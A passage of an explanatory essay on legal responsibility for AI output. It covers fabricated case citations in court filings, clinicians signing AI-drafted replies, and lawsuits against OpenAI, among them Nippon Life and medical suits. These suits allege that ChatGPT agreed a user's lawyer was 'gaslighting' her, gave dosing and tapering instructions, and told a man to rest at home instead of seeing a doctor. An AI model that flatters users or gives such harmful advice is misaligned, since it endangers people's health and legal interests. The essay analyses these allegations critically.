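The duty also covers AI output that professionals receive from other people. In a case against Qatar National Bank that the High Court in London considered in June 2025, a solicitor had filed documents with 45 citations, 18 of them to cases that didn't exist. He had taken the research from his client, who had used AI tools. The court found it extraordinary that a lawyer would rely on a client for the accuracy of legal research, and referred the solicitor to his regulator.

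Charlotin's *AI Hallucination Cases* is a public database of such decisions. It listed 2,184 on 12 October 2026, 1,492 of them in the United States, according to Vaquill AI, a software vendor. An April copy of the page gave Charlotin's total as 1,352, so the list had grown by about 60% in about six months.

The count covers decisions in which a court found or implied that a party had relied on material an AI had made up, along with some in which the use of AI was only suspected. It includes people who represented themselves and cases that ended with a warning, so it is not a count of punished lawyers. It leaves out invented citations that nobody noticed. The growth could also reflect more people using AI or opponents getting better at finding invented material, so the figures can't show whether lawyers have become more or less careful.

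Courts have responded by specifying the checks they expect. One US state changed its rules in 2026 to require filers to verify that the authorities they cite "exist and are accurately cited", according to UNC Law Library's *Handling Hallucinations*. Specialist legal research tools that look up real documents before answering still gave false or misleading answers at rates of 17% to 33%, according to a 2025 article cited by UNC Law Library. Those tools have probably improved since then, but lawyers still need to open the cases cited and check them.

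Blanchard and colleagues observe that courts treat fake citations as failures of professional verification, not as excusable tool errors. This seems fair for citations, because looking up a case takes a minute or two and the result is clear. A brief that cites only real cases but leaves out the one that defeats its argument is much harder to catch, as was the list that left out Graham's tablets.

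### The clinician's signature

Doctors and nurses answer for the notes they sign and the replies they send, whether a model, a student or a secretary drafted them. The Federation of State Medical Boards, which represents the bodies that license US doctors, said in 2024 guidance that a physician who chooses to use AI accepts responsibility for responding appropriately to its recommendations.

The legal standard is reasonable care, so after a mistake a clinician is judged against what a competent clinician would have checked. For a reply about dizziness, that would surely include the patient's medicines, any urgent symptoms and the advice on when to seek help. Correcting the tone wouldn't count for much. Wrong advice in a reply can injure someone, so the ordinary duty a clinician owes a patient matters more here than the narrow rules on financial loss.

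Since January 2025, California's AB 3030 has required clinics and doctors' offices that use generative AI to write to patients about clinical matters to include a notice that AI produced the message and explain how to reach a human. They can omit the notice if a licensed professional has read and reviewed the message. This exemption makes sense if the professional actually checks the message. But if a busy clinician sends it without checking, the patient gets no warning and has more reason to trust the message than if it had carried the notice.

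### Blame for errors that a reviewer couldn't catch

The anthropologist Madeleine Clare Elish objects to arrangements like this in *Moral Crumple Zones* (2019). A car's crumple zone absorbs the force of a crash to protect the people inside. Elish argues that the nearest human in a complex automated system can end up absorbing the blame, and that this protects the system and its designers. One of her examples is Air France flight 447, which crashed into the Atlantic in 2009. Ice blocked the speed sensors, the autopilot switched off, and the pilots suddenly had to fly by hand at high altitude, which they had had little practice doing after years of automation. Much of the public discussion afterwards was about the pilots' mistakes.

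The clinician with a queue of AI drafts fits this description closely. Suppose a hospital gives a nurse 30 minutes a day to deal with 60 drafts, or 30 seconds each. Reading a draft and checking it against the patient's record takes two minutes, so reviewing all 60 properly would take two hours. The hospital chose the software, the number of drafts and the time allowed, but only the nurse's name is on the reply. Even without such a queue, physicians in a simulation missed most of the planted errors.

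More time wouldn't remove the problem entirely. If a nurse reviews 5,000 drafts a year, 1% of them contain a serious error and she catches 95% of those errors, then

5,000 × 0.01 × 0.05 = 2.5

so two or three bad replies a year will still go out over her name. She is an excellent reviewer by any reasonable standard, and a rule that blamed her for each one would really be punishing her for the number of drafts.

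The main reply to Elish is that other people rely on the signature. A patient can't see the queue, the software or the 30 seconds. The patient takes the name at the bottom to mean that a qualified person has considered the message, and so doesn't look for a second opinion. If signers weren't responsible for drafts written by a model, every reader would need to find out how each document was produced before trusting it. People can plan around a signed document even when it contains errors. The decision in Moffatt's case has two ten-dollar mistakes in its calculation of damages, and correct sums would have given Moffatt C$20 more, but Air Canada still had to obey the order that the tribunal member signed. The signer can also refuse to sign, a power that the pilots of flight 447 did not have.

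That power is less useful to a junior nurse than to a partner at Deloitte. But the two arguments conflict only if the same person has to face both the legal claim and the blame. An employer generally answers for its employees' carelessness at work, so a patient harmed by the reply can usually claim against the hospital whether or not the nurse had enough time. Whether the hospital or a licensing board may then discipline her is a separate question, and having only 30 seconds should count heavily in her favour. The hospital may itself have been careless in how it set up the work. Different rules determine whether it can pass some of the cost on to the software's developer.

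Splitting responsibility this way also puts the cost of errors on the party that can change the queue. A hospital then has a reason to allow more time, turn off drafts for risky subjects or buy better software, none of which a nurse can do. This split works less well for people with no employer, such as a lawyer practising alone, who decides how much work to take on and answers for all of it.

Reviewers could also limit what they vouch for, as accountants already do. In an audit, accountants test a company's figures and give an opinion on them; in a review, they make limited enquiries and offer limited assurance; and in a compilation, they arrange the client's figures and offer no assurance. They issue a standard report with each, so readers know which kind of work was done. A nurse could sign a reply as "checked against your medicines and for urgent symptoms", if that is what she had time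 to do. The narrower statement would protect her only if it were true, and a patient who needed a fuller check would know to ask for one.

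## When do developers or users answer for output taken as advice?

Graham asked the question himself, so no nurse or hospital reviewed the chatbot's list of ten causes or took responsibility for it. Suppose his blood pressure tablets were making him dizzy. Two weeks after cancelling the appointment, he faints on the stairs and breaks his wrist, which costs him $10,000 in lost wages and medical bills. He can either bear that loss or try to recover it from the chatbot's developer.

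No court seems to have ordered a developer to pay for advice its chatbot gave a user. Plaintiffs in several lawsuits filed in 2026 are asking for that, but the cases are at an early stage, and most of the public information about them comes from the plaintiffs.

### The developer's defence

A developer will usually respond to a claim by first citing its terms of use. OpenAI's consumer terms that took effect in December 2024 tell users to check output for accuracy and not to treat it as a substitute for professional advice. They also cap the company's liability at the greater of $100 or what the user paid in the previous year, so someone on a $20 monthly plan could claim at most $240.

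The cap is weaker when someone is hurt. In Tunkl v. Regents (1963), California's Supreme Court refused to enforce a release that a hospital required patients to sign before admission, partly because people who need an essential service can't bargain over its terms. It is debatable whether a chatbot is essential in that sense. UK law doesn't let a business use consumer terms to exclude liability for death or injury caused by its negligence. Terms also bind only the people who accept them, so they don't stop a claim by a third party the user has harmed.

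Even if the cap fails, the terms are still evidence that the developer warned the user, which supports the argument that the user made his own choice. Graham asked for possible causes and got them. He then picked one and cancelled an appointment that the chatbot had never mentioned. For a true brainstorm, this argument is strong and would probably defeat most claims like his.

Developers can also argue that they couldn't foresee the harm. In a Florida case about a mass shooting, OpenAI told the court that it could not have known what the gunman planned and had no duty to warn, according to Law360's *OpenAI Says ChatGPT Not Liable For FSU Shooter's Crimes*. That argument is harder to make about advice, because a person who asks how to come off a medicine has stated the plan in the chat.

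### Walters v. OpenAI

Developers' best result so far came in a defamation case. In May 2023 Frederick Riehl, a journalist who covered gun rights, asked ChatGPT to summarise a lawsuit. ChatGPT answered that Mark Walters, a radio host, was accused of embezzling from a gun-rights group. Walters had nothing to do with the lawsuit. He sued OpenAI in Georgia, and in May 2025 the court ruled for the company without a trial.

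The court ruled for OpenAI for several independent reasons. No reasonable reader in Riehl's position would have taken the output as a statement of fact, because OpenAI warned users about errors and ChatGPT had replied in the same session that it couldn't open his link. Riehl established within about an hour and a half that the story was false, and he never published it. Walters also hadn't shown that OpenAI was careless, and he conceded that he had suffered no actual loss.

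The reasoning about warnings applies only in part to advice. Defamation depends on whether a reader would understand the words as a factual claim about somebody, while a claim over bad advice depends on whether the developer took reasonable care and should have expected people to act on the advice. A user can know that a chatbot makes mistakes and still reasonably act on one of its answers, just as patients act on advice from doctors they know make mistakes. Riehl was also unusually unlikely to be misled, because he had the original document, knew how to check it, and had already seen ChatGPT make things up. The warning about the link was also specific, so it was more useful than the general warning under the text box, which does little to change what people do.

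The court's ruling on negligence applies much better to Graham's case. Walters argued in effect that releasing a product known to make false statements was negligent in itself. The court rejected this because it would make a developer liable for every error, however hard it had tried to prevent them. The court required evidence of what a reasonable developer would have done differently, and Walters offered none. Graham would likewise have to name a precaution, such as having the AI ask about new medicines before listing causes of dizziness, and show that a careful developer would have taken it.

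### Nippon Life v. OpenAI

The insurer Nippon Life (2026) filed a complaint in a federal court in Illinois on 4 March. It alleges that ChatGPT helped a former claimant, Graciela Dela Torre, to attack a settlement she had already accepted.

Dela Torre had sued over disability payments and settled in January 2024. A year later she asked her lawyer about reopening the case, and he told her she couldn't. According to the complaint, she then uploaded his reply to ChatGPT and asked whether he was gaslighting her, and ChatGPT agreed that he was. She dismissed her lawyers, and ChatGPT allegedly drafted a motion to reopen the case. The court denied the motion in February 2025 on the ground that "second thoughts are not a valid reason".

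Many more filings followed. Nippon Life counts 21 motions, a subpoena and eight notices or statements in the old case, then 44 motions and similar documents and 14 requests for judicial notice in a new one. These total 88, though one document appears to be counted twice. One filing cited *Carr v. Gateway*, a case that doesn't exist under that citation. The insurer wants $300,000 for its costs, $10 million in punitive damages, and an order to stop OpenAI practising law in Illinois.

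Some of the evidence that ChatGPT wrote the filings is weak. Nippon Life points to the formatting, the tone and small icons such as a pair of scales. It also asked ChatGPT about *Carr v. Gateway* and got a confident summary, but a chatbot will sometimes describe an invented case as real when somebody else names it. Dela Torre's own words are better evidence. In one filing she described ChatGPT as a tool for people "trying to navigate the legal system without the benefit of counsel".

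Two of the insurer's three claims depend on somebody's state of mind. Interfering with a contract requires knowing about the contract and intending to cause a breach. Aiding an abuse of the courts requires knowing participation. In its May 2026 motion to dismiss, OpenAI argued that ChatGPT "does not and cannot have the requisite level of knowledge and intent". It also described ChatGPT as "a helpful tool" that advances access to justice. Kalish (2026), in *Nippon Life v. OpenAI and the Future of AI Legal Work*, accuses the company of wanting to benefit from two incompatible positions.

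The two positions are easier to reconcile than Kalish suggests. A book of legal forms can be very helpful without intending anything. But calling ChatGPT a tool led Nippon Life to reply that a tool's maker answers for it. The insurer says the relevant intention is OpenAI's, expressed in how it trained the model, and that OpenAI knew about the chats because it monitors them. The claim about knowledge is a stretch, because automated monitoring of a very large number of conversations doesn't show that anyone at OpenAI knew about one disability settlement.

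The remaining claim is that OpenAI practised law without a licence. Kalish notes that the insurer relied on an Illinois statute written for unlicensed individuals, although a later one, from 1917, bars corporations from providing legal services and looks like the obvious fit. In *GPT, Esquire*, Pierga (2026) applies a test from a Minnesota case, under which a lawyer takes on a client when a reasonable person would rely on the advice given. Pierga concludes that a human who did what ChatGPT allegedly did would probably have broken the rules, because the help concerned Dela Torre's own case and included drafting her papers.

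ChatGPT allegedly produced only drafts, and Dela Torre chose to file them under her own name. She already had a lawyer's contrary answer when she asked her question, and she worded it in a slanted way. If she were the one suing, a court would have good reason to find her reliance unreasonable. Helping someone draft a motion like hers also isn't wrong in itself. Federal rules let people ask a court to reopen a case on certain grounds within a year, and she filed two days before the deadline.

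In its complaint, Nippon Life stresses that OpenAI amended its policies on 29 October 2025 to prohibit the use of ChatGPT for tailored legal advice, and it treats OpenAI's earlier silence as complicity. US evidence rules generally stop a claimant from using a later precaution to prove earlier carelessness, because companies would otherwise hesitate to take precautions. A ban in the terms also protects nobody if the chatbot keeps answering requests for such advice. US product liability law likewise treats a warning as a poor substitute for a safer design where one is practical.

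The case was still pending in October, with no reported ruling on the motion to dismiss. Whatever the court decides, the insurer did not itself take a chatbot's advice and suffer for it, so the medical suits are closer to Graham's position.

### The medical suits

Scott Winters, a former pastor in Florida, sued OpenAI and its chief executive, Sam Altman, on 22 July 2026. He alleges that he spent months asking ChatGPT, running on GPT-4o, about symptoms including dizziness and unstable blood pressure (Quartz, 2026). It allegedly told him to stay at home, rest in a recliner and see a professional only if he had eight to ten more episodes. The Next Web's *OpenAI sued over ChatGPT's 'dangerous' medical advice* reports that doctors eventually found blood clots in both lungs and thought that lying still had probably made them worse.

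If the transcripts bear this out, Winters received something very different from Graham's list. "Rest in a recliner" is an instruction to a particular person, and the threshold of eight to ten episodes sets when he should stop. Together they amount to a recommendation, except that nobody takes responsibility for it. CBS News' *ChatGPT's medical advice nearly killed a Florida man, lawsuit against OpenAI claims* (2026) reports OpenAI's reply that the chatbot is not meant to replace medical professionals. That answers the charge that OpenAI offered ChatGPT as a doctor, but doesn't address how ChatGPT behaved.

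The other suits also allege specific instructions.

- Sam Nelson died of an accidental overdose in May 2025. In Tech Justice Law's *Parents Sue OpenAI After ChatGPT Medical Advice Results in Overdose Death*, his parents' lawyers allege that he was following ChatGPT's advice after months in which it had encouraged riskier behaviour.
- David Rosenthal, a 39-year-old from Washington, alleges that ChatGPT helped him choose medicines, gave him doses and reassured him when he went against his doctor. He entered hospital with mental health problems soon after he began using it, as reported in CBS News' *ChatGPT gave a man unlicensed medical advice, leading to mental health crisis* (2026).
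- The parents of a woman with epilepsy allege that ChatGPT designed a schedule for reducing the medicine that controlled her seizures, and that she died, according to Law360's *OpenAI Sued Over Epilepsy Death Allegedly Tied To ChatGPT*.

These claimants rely on three kinds of evidence, and they aren't equally good.

The best argument for holding developers responsible is that they could foresee the use. When OpenAI launched a health version of ChatGPT in January 2026, it said that more than 230 million people a week were already asking ChatGPT about health. In Engadget's *Family sues OpenAI, alleging ChatGPT advice led to accidental overdose*, a lawyer for Nelson's parents calls ChatGPT "a de facto medical triage system". After publishing a figure like that, a company can hardly claim it didn't foresee medical use, whatever its terms say.

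The argument about marketing depends on dates, because advertising can only have persuaded someone who saw it before relying on the answer. Tech Justice Law's *Pastor Seeks Accountability After ChatGPT Allegedly Discouraged Him From Seeking Medical Care* says that OpenAI promotes ChatGPT as a source of medical guidance. But OpenAI launched its health product only a month before it retired GPT-4o in February 2026, so the launch can't explain much of what GPT-4o's users did, and Nelson died seven months before it.

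The complaints about confident, agreeable design will depend on documents that only OpenAI has, though Nelson's parents have already found one. An early model refused to discuss recreational drugs, according to PPC Land, but a later version of OpenAI's Model Spec told ChatGPT to "inform - not influence". The same document said that "presenting information alone may be influential", which the claimants see as an admission. The instruction can also be read as an ordinary attempt not to lecture adults, and people who will take a drug regardless may be safer with accurate information about it. It would be damaging if it led ChatGPT to withhold a warning about a dangerous combination of drugs, because such a warning is also information.

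Winters, Rosenthal and the epilepsy patient's parents all allege some form of unlicensed medical practice, but that allegation may add little to a claim for damages. In Brown v. Shyne (1926), a patient became paralysed after treatment by an unlicensed chiropractor. New York's highest court held that the missing licence was not evidence of negligence, because negligence depended on how he had treated her. New York later changed that rule by statute, but the logic is still sound, since whether the advice Winters received was correct doesn't depend on a licence.

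The Next Web reports that Winters's lawyers want courts to hold chatbots to the standard of a licensed physician. A chatbot could never fully meet that standard because it can't listen to a patient's chest, as a physician can. A narrower duty would be to recognise when a question needs an examination and tell the person so, which is the opposite of what ChatGPT allegedly did.

### Whether a bad answer is a defective product

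Claimants prefer product liability to negligence where it is available, because under strict product liability the maker of a defective product pays for the injuries it causes even if nobody was careless. In February 2026 a California judge coordinated twelve suits against OpenAI, mostly about suicide and delusions rather than practical advice. National Law Review describes them as part of a growing number of such claims.

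Courts have long refused to treat ideas as products. In *Winter v. G. P. Putnam's Sons* (1991), two people needed liver transplants after eating wild mushrooms they had picked after consulting *The Encyclopedia of Mushrooms*. A US appeals court held that the publisher was not liable, because product liability covers the physical book and not what it teaches. Other courts had treated aeronautical charts as products, but the court distinguished these because a pilot uses a chart as a technical instrument, like a compass. The court added that software that doesn't work as designed might also be a product.

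The EU's top court reached a similar result in 2021. An Austrian newspaper had advised readers to treat rheumatic pain by covering the sore area with grated horseradish for two to five hours, instead of two to five minutes. A reader who left it on for about three hours had a toxic skin reaction, but the court held that the wrong advice didn't make the newspaper a defective product.

A federal judge in Florida treated Character.AI, a chatbot app for talking to invented characters, as a product where the claim arises from defects in the app "rather than ideas or expressions within the app" (quoted in Morrison Foerster's *Software Gains New Status as a Product Under Strict Liability Law*).

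That leaves a lot of room for argument about Winters. "Rest in a recliner" looks like an idea, but his lawyers can argue that the defect was a system that never sent him to a doctor over months of worsening symptoms. A developer will answer that any bad sentence can be redescribed as a failure to prevent it, which would erase the distinction if it always worked. One sensible way to divide the cases is to ask what would have fixed the problem. A case is about content if the only fix was to correct one false statement, as with the horseradish, and about design if the fix was a general behaviour, such as raising emergency care whenever someone reports fainting and breathlessness.

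Graham's list falls on the design side by that test, because its fault was an unasked question. He would still have to show that asking was worth its cost. American judges sometimes put this as a comparison, known as the Hand formula after the judge who proposed it: a precaution is reasonable if

cost of the precaution < chance of harm × size of the harm

Suppose a million people a year ask the chatbot about dizziness, and the developer adds advice to see a doctor about any new medicine. If 1% of them then pay $150 for an appointment they didn't need, the advice costs users $1.5 million. If a typical injury costs $100,000, the advice has to prevent at least 15 injuries a year to justify that cost, or one for every 67,000 people who ask. Advice about a common side effect of a common medicine could well prevent that many, but advice to see a doctor about every symptom probably wouldn't.

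### New statutes

The European Union's new Product Liability Directive, which applies to products placed on the market after 9 December 2026, counts software, including AI systems, as a product. It covers death, injury, medically recognised psychological harm, damage to property and the loss of private data. The test is whether the product was as safe as people are entitled to expect, given how the maker presents it, how people will foreseeably use it, and the needs of the group it is for. Makers can't exclude this liability through their terms of use.

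It also makes claims easier to prove. A court can order a company to disclose evidence. If the technology makes it excessively difficult to prove that a product was defective or that the defect caused the harm, the court can presume either one once the claimant has shown that it is likely.

The directive doesn't cover purely financial losses, so it wouldn't help someone who lost money on shares after following a chatbot's advice. Its preamble also states that information is not a product, which leaves the question from the horseradish case open for chatbots. A chatbot's answer is information, but software wrote it for one person, and no court has ruled on whether to treat it as information or as part of the software.

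American states have mostly regulated what a chatbot may pretend to be.

| Law | What it does | Status | Would it help Graham? |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU Product Liability Directive | Makes producers of defective software pay for injuries without proof of carelessness | Applies to products marketed after 9 December 2026 | Perhaps, if he lived in the EU and the missing question counts as a defect |
| California AB 489 | Bars AI from implying that its health advice comes from a licensed person | In force since January 2026 | No, since the chatbot never posed as a doctor |
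| Illinois therapy law (HB 1806) | Bars companies from offering therapy by AI, with fines of up to $10,000 | In force since August 2025 | No, it covers only therapy |
| Nevada AB 406 | Bars AI providers from claiming that their systems can provide mental health care | In force since July 2025 | No, for the same reason |
| New York S7263 | Would let users sue a chatbot's operator for advice that only a licensed professional may give | Still a bill in spring 2026 | Possibly, if it passed |

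Nelson's parents rely on a California provision of this kind, according to Bloomberg Law's *OpenAI Hit With Overdose Suit Targeting ChatGPT Drug Advice*. If the provision is AB 489, which took effect seven months after Nelson died, it may support their request for a court order against OpenAI better than their claim for damages.

The New York bill goes the furthest of these, because an operator couldn't escape liability just by telling users that they were talking to a machine. It would also do the most harm to people who can't get help elsewhere. It covers "information" as well as advice, so an operator worried about liability might block questions about medicines, including the one that would have helped Graham.

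### What a reasonable user checks

Courts judge a user's care by what a sensible person would have done in the same position. That depends less on the output than on the step the user is about to take. A sensible person wouldn't check anything before drinking more water, but would do some checking before cancelling a doctor's appointment for an unexplained symptom. Graham could have read the leaflet that came with his tablets or kept the appointment, though nobody would expect him to know which causes the list had left out.

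It is already fairly clear that people answer for the accuracy of their court filings. Pierga reports that in January 2026 a federal appeals court declined to punish a self-represented man who had apparently cited cases invented by AI, but reminded such litigants that they must "shoulder responsibility" for accuracy. Other courts have been harsher, imposing penalties of $2,900 in Michigan and $10,000 in Missouri. Anyone can look up whether a case exists, but it would be unfair to expect as much of people without a lawyer when they judge whether an argument is any good, because that is what they need a lawyer for.

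American courts compare a physically ill person with a careful person who has the same illness, and who may not think clearly if the illness leaves them short of oxygen. Courts have traditionally made less allowance for mental illness, though many are more lenient when deciding whether people looked after their own safety. These rules would matter to Rosenthal, who alleges that he was reassured when his judgement was at its worst. If the chat showed how unwell he was, a court would expect less of him and more of OpenAI.

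Access to a professional matters as much. Dela Torre had a lawyer who gave correct advice, and ignored it. People who can't afford a lawyer don't get that second opinion, and people representing themselves brought half the new cases in federal appeals courts in 2025. This is a problem for OpenAI's defence in the Nippon Life case, because if ChatGPT is valuable for helping people who have no lawyer, OpenAI can't also expect them to have a lawyer check its output.

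### Dividing the loss

The developer may still be liable even if Graham is partly to blame for his injury. Most American states divide the loss by fault, but their rules differ, so if he wins a negligence claim for his $10,000 loss, the amount he recovers may depend on the state.

| Graham's share of the fault | California | Illinois | Maryland |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | $10,000 | $10,000 | $10,000 |
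| 30% | $7,000 | $7,000 | Nothing |
| 60% | $4,000 | Nothing | Nothing |

In Maryland, any carelessness by the injured person defeats the claim, and Illinois bars claims by people who were mostly to blame. Under those rules, a developer can avoid all liability by proving that the user should have checked the output. California's rule, which reduces damages by the injured person's share of the fault, is fairer for AI advice because both sides will often have made a real mistake.

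A user may also recover less than he is owed if one of the companies can't pay. Say Graham lost $10,000 after using a pharmacy's chatbot built on another company's model, and a court puts 50% of the fault on the developer, 30% on the pharmacy and 20% on him. The pharmacy then goes bankrupt. If each company owes only its own share, he collects $5,000 from the developer and bears the pharmacy's $3,000 as well as his own $2,000. If the companies are jointly liable, he can collect the full $8,000 from the developer. The EU directive makes them jointly liable, which seems better here because the developer chose to do business with the pharmacy and Graham couldn't have known whether it was solvent.

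None of these rules helps if nobody sues. At $300 an hour, a lawyer's fees would match Graham's $10,000 loss after about 33 hours, and most losses from bad advice are much smaller than his. Public authorities can act for many people at once. Eight state attorneys general sued OpenAI on 14 October 2026, though many of their claims resemble earlier ones against Meta over social media, according to Bernard and Hendrix (2026), in *Another Week of Lawsuits Piling Up at OpenAI*. For now, a user who loses $300 on an unsuitable tax idea will in practice bear that loss.
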